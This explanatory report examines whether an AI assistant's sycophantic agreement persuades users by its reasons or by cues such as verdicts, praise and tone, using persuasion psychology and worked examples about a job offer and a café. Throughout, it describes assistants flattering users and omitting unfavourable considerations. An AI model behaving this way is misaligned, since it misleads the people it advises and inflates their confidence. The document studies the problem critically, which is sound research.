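# Whether an AI Assistant's Agreement Persuades by Its Arguments or by Surface Cues

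## The question and the two routes to persuasion

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for advice as well as facts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. The assistants often take the side of whoever is asking. When they do this more than the facts or the merits warrant, researchers call it sycophancy and worry that it makes people overconfident.

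Suppose a woman has nearly decided to turn down a promotion because it would mean moving to another city. She describes the offer to an AI assistant and asks whether she is making a mistake. The assistant tells her she is right to stay, compliments her on knowing her own priorities, and gives four reasons against moving, but leaves out the higher salary. She ends the conversation more certain of her decision and writes to her manager that evening. The four reasons might have made her more certain, if she read them and thought them good. But the opening agreement might have been enough by itself, as might the compliment or her feeling that a machine has no stake in where she lives. Psychologists were studying this kind of question with human speakers decades before AI assistants existed.

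### What counts as sycophancy

In the dictionary sense, a sycophant flatters powerful people for personal gain. Research on AI mostly defines sycophancy by behaviour rather than motive, since nobody can observe what an assistant intends. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, credit Sharma and colleagues with the widely adopted definition, a tendency to give answers that fit the user's beliefs in preference to true ones. This definition works well when the correct answers are known. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), for instance, counts agreement as sycophantic only if the assistant repeats a user's false claim even though it has shown that it can produce the right answer under a neutral prompt.

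No answer key exists for the promotion, so definitions of sycophancy meant for advice are wider. Cheng and Lee's group define it as excessive agreement, flattery or validation, and note that it can even contradict the user's words, as when a person writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you." *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error. It defines sycophancy as affirming the user at the expense of independent judgement or appropriate correction, so politeness, warmth and genuine agreement are not sycophantic in themselves.

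Researchers have not agreed on what sycophancy means. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Most included slanted framing of the user's position, but the experts were split over softened feedback and a deferential tone. Research has concentrated on the easier cases. Of the 70 papers, 44 deal with assistants that openly give way on a checkable claim, and only 16 with assistants that quietly favour the user's opinion through framing, selective evidence or the omission of alternatives. The promotion discussed in this report falls largely in the second group.

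Sycophancy, defined broadly enough to cover all this, is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users beyond what the facts or the merits warrant. Whether a reply is sycophantic therefore depends on whether the merits support it, which is a separate question from how it persuades. If staying really is the better choice for the woman, "you're right" is correct and not sycophantic. It could still affect her in exactly the same way as a sycophantic reply, because she has no independent assessment of the merits to check it against.

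### Persuading someone who already agrees

Persuasion usually means changing someone's mind. The classic experiments presented positions that participants opposed and measured how far their attitudes shifted. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had students listen to a case for making them sit an extra exam before graduation. When an assistant agrees with a user, the user already holds the view, so if the conversation changes anything, it changes how strongly they hold it and what they do about it.

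Researchers therefore look at outcomes other than conversion. *Attitude extremity* is how far a view lies from the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, the midpoint is 4, so a person who moves from 5 to 6 goes from an extremity of 1 to 2. *Attitude certainty* is how sure the person is of the view, wherever it lies on the scale, so someone can be entirely certain that a proposal is middling. *Choice* is what the person decides or intends to do, such as sending the email.

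A group's average position can hide a shift toward the extremes. Suppose half of a group start at 3 and half at 5, and after an assistant agrees with all of them, they move to 2 and 6. The average is still 4, so a researcher who compared only the averages would report no effect, even though everyone had moved away from the middle.

The social psychologist Leon Festinger held that people want their opinions to be correct and, when they have no absolute standard, check them against the opinions of others. Finding that others share an attitude makes a person more confident in it, which is a reason to expect agreement to affect certainty in particular. Agreement is also likely to bias how people think about the message itself. *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) lists the position a message takes among the most powerful sources of such bias, since people lean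 against messages that oppose their views and towards messages that favour them.

### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, researchers had found that almost every factor they studied increased persuasion in some experiments, had no effect in others and reduced it in the rest. Even expert speakers were only sometimes more persuasive than amateurs. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo offered a way to sort these findings, which they set out in full in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986).

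They start from Festinger's premise that people want to hold correct attitudes, and add that nobody can examine everything. Their example is a message from the Secretary of the Treasury in favour of a tax reform. One citizen comes to support the plan after going to the library, consulting a tax attorney and recalculating his own taxes under the new system. Another supports it with far less effort, because the Secretary seems credible.

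How carefully people think about a message depends on their motivation and ability. They are more motivated when the topic affects them personally or when they are responsible for the outcome. Motivation also varies with temperament, especially need for cognition, a person's stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on knowing something about the subject, understanding the message and being free from distraction. Careful thought requires both motivation and ability, so a person who badly wants to judge a medical claim but knows no medicine may have to rely on who is making it.

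*Elaboration* is how much a person thinks about the merits of a message. It means relating the arguments to what one already knows and so producing thoughts that the message did not contain, which takes more than attention or memory. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and tests each answer against what he remembers of the subject. The other has not studied and reasons that "a" is seldom correct or that he has already marked "c" twice. The second student may be thinking hard, but not about the substance of the question. Elaboration runs along a continuum from no thought about the arguments to a full weighing of every one.

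The theory's two routes describe what happens towards the ends of that continuum. On the *central route*, people change their attitudes because they think about the merits of the arguments. Mostly favourable thoughts move them towards the message, and mostly unfavourable ones can move them away from it. On the *peripheral route*, people think little about the arguments and change their attitudes because of a simple feature, called a *peripheral cue*, such as an expert source or a long list of points. The cue may attach a pleasant feeling to the proposal or prompt a rule of thumb, such as that experts are usually right. The less people scrutinise the arguments, the more these cues influence their attitudes.

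Any feature of a message can persuade by either route, depending on the audience. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with riders in mountain scenery and a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. Smokers over fifty might study the list if it dealt with health, while teenage non-smokers might notice only that it is long. For teenagers who smoke to look tough, the scenery could be the real argument, since they want a cigarette for its image. A feature can also affect persuasion by changing how much people think about the message or how favorable those thoughts are.

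The central route also doesn't guarantee sound judgement. It includes both relatively objective elaboration, in which people recognise the strengths of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones, and elaboration biased towards an answer they already favour. People who reconsider a matter later have to rely on the arguments they remember, which may well be the ones that support their own side. The woman with the job offer could weigh her four reasons carefully and still never think about the salary.

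The theory's main prediction about consequences is that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counter-arguments better and guide behaviour more than attitudes formed by the peripheral route. Thinking a matter through involves going over the relevant beliefs many times, which connects them and makes them easier to recall, so people can draw on their reasons when someone challenges the view or when they need to act. People who rely on a cue form far fewer of these connections. People may also feel more confident in a view simply because they notice that they have thought hard about it.

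Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, introduced in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), makes much the same distinction between *systematic* processing, in which people work through the arguments, and *heuristic* processing, in which they apply a learned rule such as "people generally agree with people they like". People process systematically when they care more about being right than about saving effort, but Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) stress that they must also be able to.

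Chaiken also tested the prediction about persistence. Her students read an interview in which a likeable or unlikeable university administrator gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Those who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments and ignored how likeable he was, and those who did not expect to discuss it did the reverse. When an experimenter posing as a campus pollster telephoned them about ten days later, opinion change based on content had lasted better than change based on liking. This is evidence for the prediction, although the delay was short and students had rated the topics (sleep habits and the university calendar) as neither important nor unimportant.

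### Telling the routes apart

People's own accounts of why they changed their minds don't reliably show which route they took, so the psychologists test for the route in their experiments. They write two versions of a message with the same conclusion, one with strong reasons and one with weak reasons, and pretest the reasons to make sure they provoke different thoughts. If the strong version persuades much more than the weak one, people must have been thinking about the reasons, because the versions differ only in their reasons. If a cue persuades people equally well with strong or weak reasons, they were not thinking much about the reasons.

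This logic could be applied to an agreeing assistant. Three groups of users who lean the same way on some question all read a reply that opens with "you're right". The reply then gives strong reasons to one group, weak reasons to another and none to the third. If the first group becomes two points more extreme on a nine-point scale and the others hardly move, the strong reasons caused the shift. If all three groups become one point more extreme, the reasons added nothing, and the statement of agreement, or something else the replies had in common, was enough. Real results can fall between these two outcomes.

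Comparing how well strong and weak arguments persuade also shows which features change how much people think. Distraction is the standard example in Petty and Briñol. It makes strong arguments less persuasive by disrupting favourable thoughts, and weak arguments more persuasive by disrupting objections. A researcher who tested only one kind of argument would conclude that distraction hurts persuasion or that it helps, depending on which kind they used.

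The versions have to contain the same number of reasons. Petty and colleagues objected that in Chaiken's experiment, a student who ignored the content could still see that six arguments are more than two and side with the longer list. Adding weak reasons to a message makes it more persuasive to people who are not thinking about it, but less persuasive to people who are. The 1983 advertising study *Central and Peripheral Routes* instead varied the quality of the arguments and the fame of the people endorsing the product. Readers with a stake in the product were influenced more by argument quality and less by celebrity than readers without one.

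Two objections bear on how far to trust the method. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes Daniel O'Keefe's complaint that the theory is hard to prove wrong. If strong reasons fail to beat weak ones among people who are supposed to be thinking hard, its defenders can always reply that the reasons were badly chosen or that the people were not really thinking. The complaint is fair against the theory as a whole, but it matters less for a single experiment in which the strong reasons do win. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) objected to the division into two routes, arguing for a single route on which cues and arguments are both just evidence. Their point has some force for agreement, since a well-informed adviser's agreement is itself some reason to think you are right.

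A large gap between strong and weak reasons shows that users weighed the reasons they were given, but not whether any were missing. All four points against moving could be true and strong, and the woman could weigh each one properly, but the reply would still mislead her because of what it left out.

The answer matters to the companies that build assistants because it determines what they would need to change. If the compliment and the warm tone cause the effect, a developer can reword the reply, keep every fact in it and expect the user's excess confidence to shrink. According to the theory, any remaining effect should also fade fairly soon. If the selected reasons cause the effect, a dry, neutral reply with the same four points and the same gap would persuade her about as well, and the resulting view should last longer and be more likely to guide what she does. The developer would then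 have to change which reasons the assistant gives. The bare verdict, "you're right", is harder to classify. It may well work as a cue, but removing it changes what the assistant says as well as how it sounds.

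## The parts of an agreeing reply and what each can do

A researcher can find out which part of an agreeing reply persuades people by writing replies that differ in only one part.

Suppose a man is leaning towards leaving his office job to open a café. He tells an AI assistant that he once managed a restaurant for six years and that a shop beside the station has come up for rent. His partner objects that the lease would run for five years while their savings would last for one, and that they would be giving up a steady salary. He thinks he should go ahead anyway, and asks for the assistant's opinion. The assistant could answer in any of these ways:

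| What the reply contains | Wording |
|---|---|
| No verdict | "This is a big decision for both of you." |
| Verdict only | "You should open the café." |
| Verdict and supporting reasons | "You should open the café. You have run a restaurant before, and the station would bring customers." |
| Verdict, supporting reasons and objections | "You should open the café. You have run a restaurant before, and the station would bring customers. But the lease would outlast your savings by four years, and you would lose a steady salary." |
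| Verdict and validation | "You should open the café. It takes courage to go after what you want." |
| Verdict in a warmer tone | "Hi there! I'd say go ahead and open that café." |
| Verdict at greater length | "You have asked whether to open the café or stay in your present job. I have read your message, and my answer to that question is that you should open the café." |

Neither "You should open the café" nor "This is a big decision" gives him a reason or a compliment, so if the first made him surer than the second, the verdict alone would have caused the difference. His experience and the station are two reasons for opening the café. Adding the partner's two objections makes the reply less one-sided. If one-sidedness is the number of reasons for his view minus the number against it, the objections lower it from two to zero.

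The effect of leaving out an objection depends on what he already knows. He has heard his partner's objections, so a reply without them hides nothing from him, although it may make them seem less serious than they did at home. But if the station were about to close for two years of building work, and he didn't know and the assistant left it out, he couldn't take the closure into account.

The remaining parts are harder to isolate than they look in the table. "It takes courage" praises him without giving a reason. "You obviously know how to run a kitchen" also flatters him, but it gives a reason to think the café would succeed, so researchers who used it could not tell whether he had responded to the compliment or to the reason. Tone can be hard to separate from the verdict too, because although a friendly greeting doesn't affect the verdict, "definitely!" might make it seem stronger. Reasons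 also make a reply longer, so a fair comparison needs padding in the reply without them.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) came closer to this ideal than most studies. In it, 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that either moved towards the user's opinion or stayed balanced, and that was either complimentary or neutral. This design separates what the chatbot said from how it said it, but each half still contains more than one part. The complimentary chatbot combined praise with more informal writing, so validation and tone changed together. The chatbot that moved towards the user's opinion changed both its overall position and the considerations it raised.

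### Content means two things

"Content" covers both the verdict and the reasons, and many studies change them together. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute and an AI's reply to it. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict of their own with an AI. People who got affirming replies rated themselves (or the person in the story) as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. The affirming replies gave a different verdict, since they took the user's side. But when the researchers went back over the replies, they found that the affirming ones were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. They suggest that this narrower focus may be one reason people became less willing to repair the relationship. Comparing the two kinds of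 reply can't show how much of the effect came from the missing perspective and how much from hearing "you're right".

Two more groups would help separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict. Suppose café-minded users rate their certainty on a nine-point scale, averaging 5.0 after balanced reasons and no verdict, and 6.2 after one-sided reasons and a favourable verdict. The difference of 1.2 could come from the reasons, the verdict or both. Now suppose one extra group gets balanced reasons with a favourable verdict and averages 5.2, while the other gets one-sided reasons with no verdict and averages 6.0. The reasons would account for 1.0 of the difference and the verdict for 0.2. If both extra groups averaged 5.2, each part would add only 0.2 by itself, and the other 0.8 would appear only when users got the two together. Even this design is imperfect, since a user who reads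 two reasons for the café and none against it will probably guess the verdict.

Social psychologists have long studied verdicts and reasons in separate literatures, both of which Wood (2000) reviews in *Attitude Change*. In persuasion research, people receive a message with arguments, while in research on social influence they usually learn only someone else's position. Across both literatures, Wood identifies three concerns that lead people to change their attitudes or resist change: their view of themselves, their relations with other people (including the rewards and punishments those people control), and their wish to understand reality correctly. A bare verdict could appeal to any of these. The man might like to see himself as someone who takes risks, he might want somebody's approval after arguing with his partner, or he might take the agreement as a sign that he is right.

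### Agreement and praise as social influence

Psychologists studied agreement and praise as ways of winning people over long before chatbots used either. In his 1964 book *Ingratiation*, the psychologist Edward Jones described tactics people use to make themselves attractive to someone whose favour they want. One is opinion conformity, or expressing views the other person already holds, and another is praising that person. In the café replies, the verdict is an example of opinion conformity and the remark about courage is an example of praise.

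These tactics tend to work, at least in getting people to like whoever uses them. In experiments that Donn Byrne began in the early 1960s, people read a questionnaire that a stranger had supposedly filled in, and liked the stranger better when the answers matched their own. Sun and Wang summarise later research as showing that praise and affirmation often create a good impression, that people place more trust in those who share their opinions, and that people readily accept positive feedback without examining it.

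Being liked can then make a speaker more persuasive. In another experiment from Chaiken (1980), separate from the interview study, students read either one argument from a likable person or five from an unlikable one. Students with little stake in the issue changed their opinions more after the single argument from the likable person. Students with a high stake changed slightly more after the five arguments. Someone deciding whether to give up his salary has a very high stake, so liking ought to matter less to him.

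This research also differs from the café case because an ingratiator typically agrees with someone about one thing to get something else, such as a promotion or a sale. The man's assistant agrees with him about the café, which is also the decision on which we want to measure the agreement's effect. If he likes the assistant better for agreeing, that may explain why he trusts its advice on coffee machines next week, but it explains less directly why he is surer about the café today.

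In *Silicon sycophants*, the best-known experiment on praise from a machine, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a cooperative task with a computer that gave them "sincere praise", "flattery" or generic comments. The people in the flattery group knew that the computer's compliments had nothing to do with their performance. Even so, compared with those who got generic comments, they felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. People who received sincere praise responded in much the same way.

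So the compliments affected even people who knew the praise was empty. Participants' higher ratings of their own performance matter most here, because they are beliefs about what the computer had praised, whereas the other ratings mostly concern mood and liking. But the three groups were very small, with only 41 people in total. Praise is also hard to separate from a verdict in a task like this one, since telling someone they did well is both.

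Lee (2008) used a trivia game to separate praise from factual feedback more clearly. One group got only factual feedback, and the other also got praise for its performance. Praise again improved people's impressions of the computer, though not for every kind of user and display.

Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, challenged the idea that people treat computers so much like people. Everyone in their experiment had a structured text conversation with a computer, but some thought they were talking to a person, and they behaved differently from those who knew it was a computer. Today's assistants write far more fluently than the programs in any of these experiments, but their users still know they are talking to a machine, so the older findings on human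 flatterers are only a rough guide to the effects of an assistant's praise.

### Five jobs for one feature

No part of a reply always persuades by the same route. In their 2008 review, Petty and Briñol list five roles that any feature of a message can play, and agreement could plausibly play all of them. A feature can be a cue, serve as an argument, bias people's thoughts, change how much they think, or change how confident they are in those thoughts.

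When agreement works as a cue, the reader needs to think very little. A man who reads "You should open the café" may feel pleased and so think better of his plan, or he may assume that the assistant is right because it seems knowledgeable.

Agreement serves as an argument when he treats it as evidence about the café, reasoning that an informed adviser would be less likely to approve of a bad plan. Praise can also serve as an argument. If his real worry is that he lacks the nerve to run a business, being called courageous is directly relevant, provided he has some reason to believe it.

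Bias takes effect while he reads the rest of the reply. Suppose the assistant mentions that the rent is £2,000 a month. After "You should open the café", he might work out how many coffees would cover it. After "I'd be careful", he might think of the months when nobody comes in.

He may also be biased before he reads the reply, because people have attitudes they would like to hold as well as attitudes they do hold. If he wishes he felt surer about the café, he has a motive to read an agreeing reply generously. DeMarree, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *On the pursuit of desired attitudes*, asked 112 students how they felt about McDonald's and how they would ideally like to feel. For 69 of them, the answers differed. The ideal attitude helped predict how likely they thought they were to eat there in the next month, even after the researchers controlled for the actual attitude. In further studies,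 desired attitudes also predicted which information people looked for and how they processed it.

He might become surer even without a reply. Across five datasets, Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues found that the political and moral attitudes people wished they held predicted how their actual attitudes later changed, though they received no new information. Researchers who measure users' attitudes only before and after an agreeing reply could therefore credit the assistant with a change that users brought about themselves. They need a comparison group that waits the same length of time and gets either no reply or a neutral one.

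### Confidence in one's own thoughts

The effect on confidence is the hardest to assign to either route, and it may be especially important for agreement. Earlier researchers had studied how much people think about a message and whether their thoughts are favourable. In 2002 Richard Petty, Pablo Briñol and Zakary Tormala argued that it also matters how much people trust those thoughts, an idea they called the self-validation hypothesis. The man may think "commuters would stop for coffee" and then wonder whether he is only guessing. The more he trusts the thought, the more it affects his attitude.

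They tested the idea in four studies. In one of them, people read a message, wrote down their thoughts about it, and then recalled times when they had felt either confident or doubtful. These memories had nothing to do with the message, but they changed how much people relied on the thoughts they had written. More confidence led to more persuasion when those thoughts were mostly favourable, and to less when they were mostly unfavourable. The effects were most likely when people were thinking a lot.

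A good mood can do the same thing. Briñol, Petty and Barden (2007), in *Happiness Versus Sadness as a Determinant of Thought Confidence in Persuasion*, made people feel happy or sad after they had read a message and listed their thoughts. The happy people had more confidence in their thoughts, so the quality of the arguments made more difference to their attitudes. If happiness had acted as a simple cue, it would have pushed people towards the message whether its arguments were strong or weak. Validation, such as a compliment that puts the man in a good mood, might therefore make him trust whatever he is already thinking, including his doubts.

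Psychologists usually test self-validation with thoughts about a message that somebody else wrote, but a person who asks an assistant for advice has often already thought about the decision and typed some of that thinking into the question. The man has thought about the station, his years in the restaurant and his savings. When the assistant replies "You should open the café", he may conclude that his own reasoning was sound. He could become more certain without learning any new facts or liking the assistant more.

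Self-validation therefore fits neither route neatly. The verdict looks like a cue because it contains no reasons, but its effect depends on the reasons the man came up with himself, and it should be strongest if he has thought hard. If agreement works this way, the people who have considered a decision most carefully could gain the most certainty from hearing "you're right".

The effect of a speaker's credibility also depends on when people learn of it. In experiments with human speakers, learning of it after the message mainly changed how much people trusted their own thoughts, while learning of it beforehand changed whether those thoughts were favourable. In a chat, the assistant's verdict tends to come after the user's own thinking and before the assistant's reasons, so it could both make the man trust what he has already thought and bias his reading of those reasons.

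A researcher could test for self-validation with the verdict-only reply. Half of the users would first write down what attracts them to the café, and the other half what worries them. Everyone would then read either "You should open the café" or a neutral sentence, and rate their attitude to the café and their trust in the thoughts they had written. If the verdict worked purely as a cue, it should improve attitudes about equally in both groups. If it made people trust whatever was on their minds, it should improve attitudes much more among those who had listed attractions, and might even strengthen the others' worries. However, a user could take the verdict as a sign that his worries were mistaken. It would then increase trust in one set of thoughts and reduce it in the other, which is why the study should measure trust as well as attitudes.

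Not every agreeing source will have this effect. In one of the three studies in *Source Credibility and Persuasion*, people read a message they already agreed with. When the arguments were strong and people wanted support for their view, a highly credible source seemed to make them more confident in their thoughts. That describes the man fairly well if he trusts the assistant and is tired of arguing with his partner. But this is only one study, and its participants read strong arguments, so it doesn't show that a verdict without arguments would have been enough.

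### How closely people read a message they agree with

Agreement can also make people think more or less about a message. Jason Clark and Duane Wegener explain this with their discrepancy motives model. When a message opposes people's views, they want to defend themselves, so they look hardest at messages that seem likely to be a serious challenge. When a message supports their views, they want to strengthen what they already think, and they look harder if they fear the support will be inadequate. If their view already feels secure and the support seems reliable, they have little reason to examine the message.

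A view feels more secure when it comes to mind quickly. In *Attitude accessibility and message processing*, Clark, Wegener and Fabrigar (2008) measured how easily people's attitudes came to mind in one experiment and manipulated it in another, then gave people strong or weak arguments. People whose attitudes came to mind easily examined the message more closely than others did when it opposed their view, and less closely when it agreed with them.

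Ambivalence has the opposite effect on agreeing messages. In a separate paper from the same year, the same three psychologists found that people with mixed feelings scrutinised messages on their own side more closely than people without them. An agreeing message can help such people resolve their conflict, so they have a reason to consider its arguments. The man in the café example may skim the reply if he has been telling friends about the café for months, because his opinion comes to mind at once. But if his partner's objections still trouble him, he may study every reason the assistant gives for ignoring them.

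How the user sees the assistant also matters. *Source Expertise and Persuasion* (Clark, Wegener and colleagues, 2012) reports two studies in which people examined an agreeing message more closely when it came from a non-expert than when it came from an expert. They expected a non-expert to support their view badly, and this expectation accounted for the extra scrutiny. When a message opposed their view, they read it more closely if it came from an expert. *Source entitativity and the processing of persuasive messages*, a doctoral dissertation that Wegener supervised, reports six studies with a similar pattern, in which people read an agreeing message more carefully when its source seemed unlikely to bring about what it recommended.

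None of these experiments used an AI assistant, but the findings on expertise suggest that if the man regards the assistant as an expert, its agreement may lead him to check its reasons less, and weak reasons would then persuade him nearly as well as strong ones. If he thinks of it as a program that agrees with everybody, he may read the same reasons more critically, and weak ones should do less to persuade him about the café. Sun and Wang suggest that compliments could also make users read more critically, because praise on top of agreement may make them wonder what the chatbot is trying to achieve.

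## How argument quality is tested and what the tests found

Psychologists test how closely people read a message by comparing the effects of strong and weak arguments, so their results depend on how they choose the arguments. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo collected arguments for a proposal and asked people to think about them carefully. They called an argument strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it produced mostly unfavourable ones.

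The usual proposal in these studies was that university students should have to pass an exam in their main subject before graduating. The standard materials contain eighteen short arguments for the exam, nine strong and nine weak. One strong argument cites a study in which average grades rose by 31 per cent at Duke University after it introduced the exam, compared with 8 per cent at similar universities without one. Another is that graduates would get higher starting salaries. The weak arguments include claims that the exam would make students more anxious and that it would win more support from parents.

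Researchers can also check what people are thinking with a thought-listing task, in which participants read the message, spend a few minutes writing down whatever came to mind, and mark each thought as positive, negative or neutral. Independent judges mostly sort the thoughts the same way. If strong arguments persuade by the central route, people who read them should list more favourable thoughts than people who read weak ones. But the lists are weaker evidence than they look, because someone who disliked the exam from the start might list objections to justify that dislike.

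The strong and weak versions must match in length and number of arguments, and they should be equally easy to follow. If the weak version were also more confusing, readers might reject it because they did not understand it.

Messages that agree with people need their own pretest, since people lean towards messages that favour their views and may like an argument that annoys opponents. A researcher testing replies to the man who wants to open a café should therefore pretest the reasons on people who already want to open one. Otherwise, weak reasons might persuade him as well as strong ones only because he doesn't find them weak.

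### The 1981 exam experiment

The best-known test of the two routes is a 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor wanted ideas for policy changes, and that the psychology department was helping to rate recorded policy statements for possible broadcast on campus radio. The students thought their job was to judge broadcast quality, and each listened over headphones to the same man arguing for the exam.

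The researchers varied how much the exam would affect the students, the statement's supposed source, and the quality of its arguments. Half the students read that the changes would take effect the following year, and half that they would take effect in ten years, after the students had left. Half believed the statement came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and half believed it came from a class at a local high school. The strong version gave eight arguments based on statistics and other data, including one that the exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version gave eight arguments based more on opinions and examples, including one that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

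Afterwards the students rated the exam. The researchers converted the ratings to standard scores, on which 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| When the exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

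When the exam would start next year, strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones by about 1.1 points on average, while the Carnegie Commission persuaded them more than the high-school class by only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the gap between strong and weak arguments shrank to about 0.3, and the gap between the sources grew to about 0.7. Only the 1.1 and 0.7 differences were statistically significant. Students responded mainly to the arguments when they had something at stake, and mainly to the source otherwise.

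Another 18 students gave their opinion of the exam without hearing any message, and averaged −0.18. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments for an exam next year, one from each source, were significantly more favourable than these students. Persuasion by an expert therefore can't explain all of the Carnegie Commission's large advantage among the other students. Some of it may have come from students turning against a proposal because schoolchildren had written it. Experiments on AI assistants have the same problem if they compare agreement only with disagreement. A gap between the two could mean that agreement made people surer, that disagreement made them less sure, or both.

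Petty and colleagues also asked the students to list as many of the arguments as they could remember. On average they recalled 4.2 of the eight strong arguments and 3.2 of the weak ones. But among students who heard the same version, those who remembered more of it were no more likely to agree with it, and students facing the exam next year remembered no more than the rest. Agreement apparently depended on how the students judged the arguments. A memory test would therefore be a poor way to find out whether a user had weighed an assistant's reasons.

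The study did not fully separate the source from the arguments, because the arguments also changed how qualified students thought the source was. On an 11-point scale, students rated the Carnegie Commission's qualifications at 6.8 and the high-school class's at 5.7, a fairly small difference. Argument quality made a larger difference: students who heard strong arguments rated the author's qualifications at 7.6, and those who heard weak ones rated them at 4.9. So people judge a source partly by what it says, and an assistant that gives good reasons about the café may seem more expert. If the man then trusts its verdict more, the reasons have affected him both directly and by making the assistant seem more expert.

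Opening the café would cost the man his salary, so he most resembles the students facing an exam next year. These results suggest that the assistant's reasons should matter more to him than its standing as a source. But those students heard a proposal they had reason to dislike, and the later study found that people with a firm view read less closely when a message agrees with them. It is therefore risky to assume that a high stake will have the same effect on him.

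### When the number of reasons persuades

In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo used the same exam to test the effects of argument quality and number separately. Students read either three or nine arguments, strong or weak, for an exam that would start the next year or in ten years. Students who would not have to take the exam agreed more with nine arguments than with three, and quality made little difference to them. Students who would have to take it responded to quality. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three did, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three did.

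Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest how a list could persuade someone who hardly reads it. If the compelling messages people have seen tended to be longer and more detailed than the weak ones, people may have learned to treat length as a sign of strength. They can see how long a message is at a glance, whereas judging the quality of its arguments usually takes careful reading.

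This makes it harder to say that an assistant's reasons were what persuaded someone. Suppose the assistant gives the man nine reasons to open the café, three good and six poor. If he skims the reply, he may become surer because there are nine. If he reads it closely, he could end up less sure than if he had seen only the three good ones. Removing the poor reasons would then make the reply less persuasive to people who skim it and more persuasive to people who read it closely.

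According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, many studies have used the exam arguments and confirmed that strong ones persuade highly involved people more than weak ones do. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, combined tests of the theory's predictions about argument quality. But a meta-analysis can't correct a flaw that the studies share, such as a problem with the exam arguments.

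### Do readers notice bad arguments?

Daniel O'Keefe argued that the theory is hard to prove wrong because of how Petty and Cacioppo define a strong argument. In 1990 he compared the finding that strong arguments persuade people who are thinking to the statement "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." If an argument counts as strong only because it persuades people who think about it, the finding is true by definition.

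The comparison is a little unfair to the 1981 experiment, which found that students think harder about an exam next year than about one in ten years, and that an expert source matters less to them when they do. Neither finding follows from the definition. But O'Keefe is right that the definition doesn't establish whether the strong arguments were good. A fallacy that everyone liked would pass the pretest as a strong argument. So even if an assistant's strong reasons persuade users much better than its weak ones, the users might have missed a mistake in the strong ones.

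O'Keefe (1995), in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, accepted that the strong exam arguments were better by ordinary standards. For example, they had more relevant evidence and promised more desirable benefits. Van Enschot, Hustinx and Hoeken checked this in *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002). Two judges analysed all eighteen arguments using a list of critical questions, such as whether something else could explain a rise in grades. They gave unfavourable answers to 3 per cent of the questions for the strong arguments and 25 per cent for the weak ones. So in this case readers did prefer the better arguments.

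It is less clear what the readers were responding to. An argument that the exam would raise salaries can fail because readers don't want higher salaries, or because the exam wouldn't raise them. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, called the desirability of the outcome "valence" and its likelihood "strength", and argued that the usual materials mix the two. Their participants thought the strong and weak exam arguments differed only in how desirable the outcomes were. The Dutch judges found differences in both, which suggests that the evidence in the weak arguments was worse and that ordinary readers missed the difference.

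The Dutch researchers then tested this directly. They gave 60 students at the University of Nijmegen a text that promised three benefits from an oral final exam: higher grades, better teachers and higher starting salaries. Every student read about the same benefits, but half got flawed evidence for them:

| Promised benefit | Sound version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Higher grades | Grades rose by 34 per cent after the exam began | The same rise, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials |
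| Better teachers | The education ministry said that teachers had improved | A teacher said so |
| Higher salaries | Examples from two universities | One example from a hotel and catering school |

The flaws made no difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who thought they would have to take the exam the next year. The students listed 302 positive or negative thoughts about the text, only two of which mentioned a flaw. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on attitudes. The thought count is harder to dismiss, especially since the researchers had run several pilots to check whether readers could see the flaws.

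In a follow-up, *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied both the desirability of the benefits and the evidence for them. Texts that promised more desirable benefits were more persuasive, but better evidence didn't make texts more persuasive. How involved the readers were made no difference either. This is also a problem for the two-route theory, which predicts that argument quality should matter most to involved readers.

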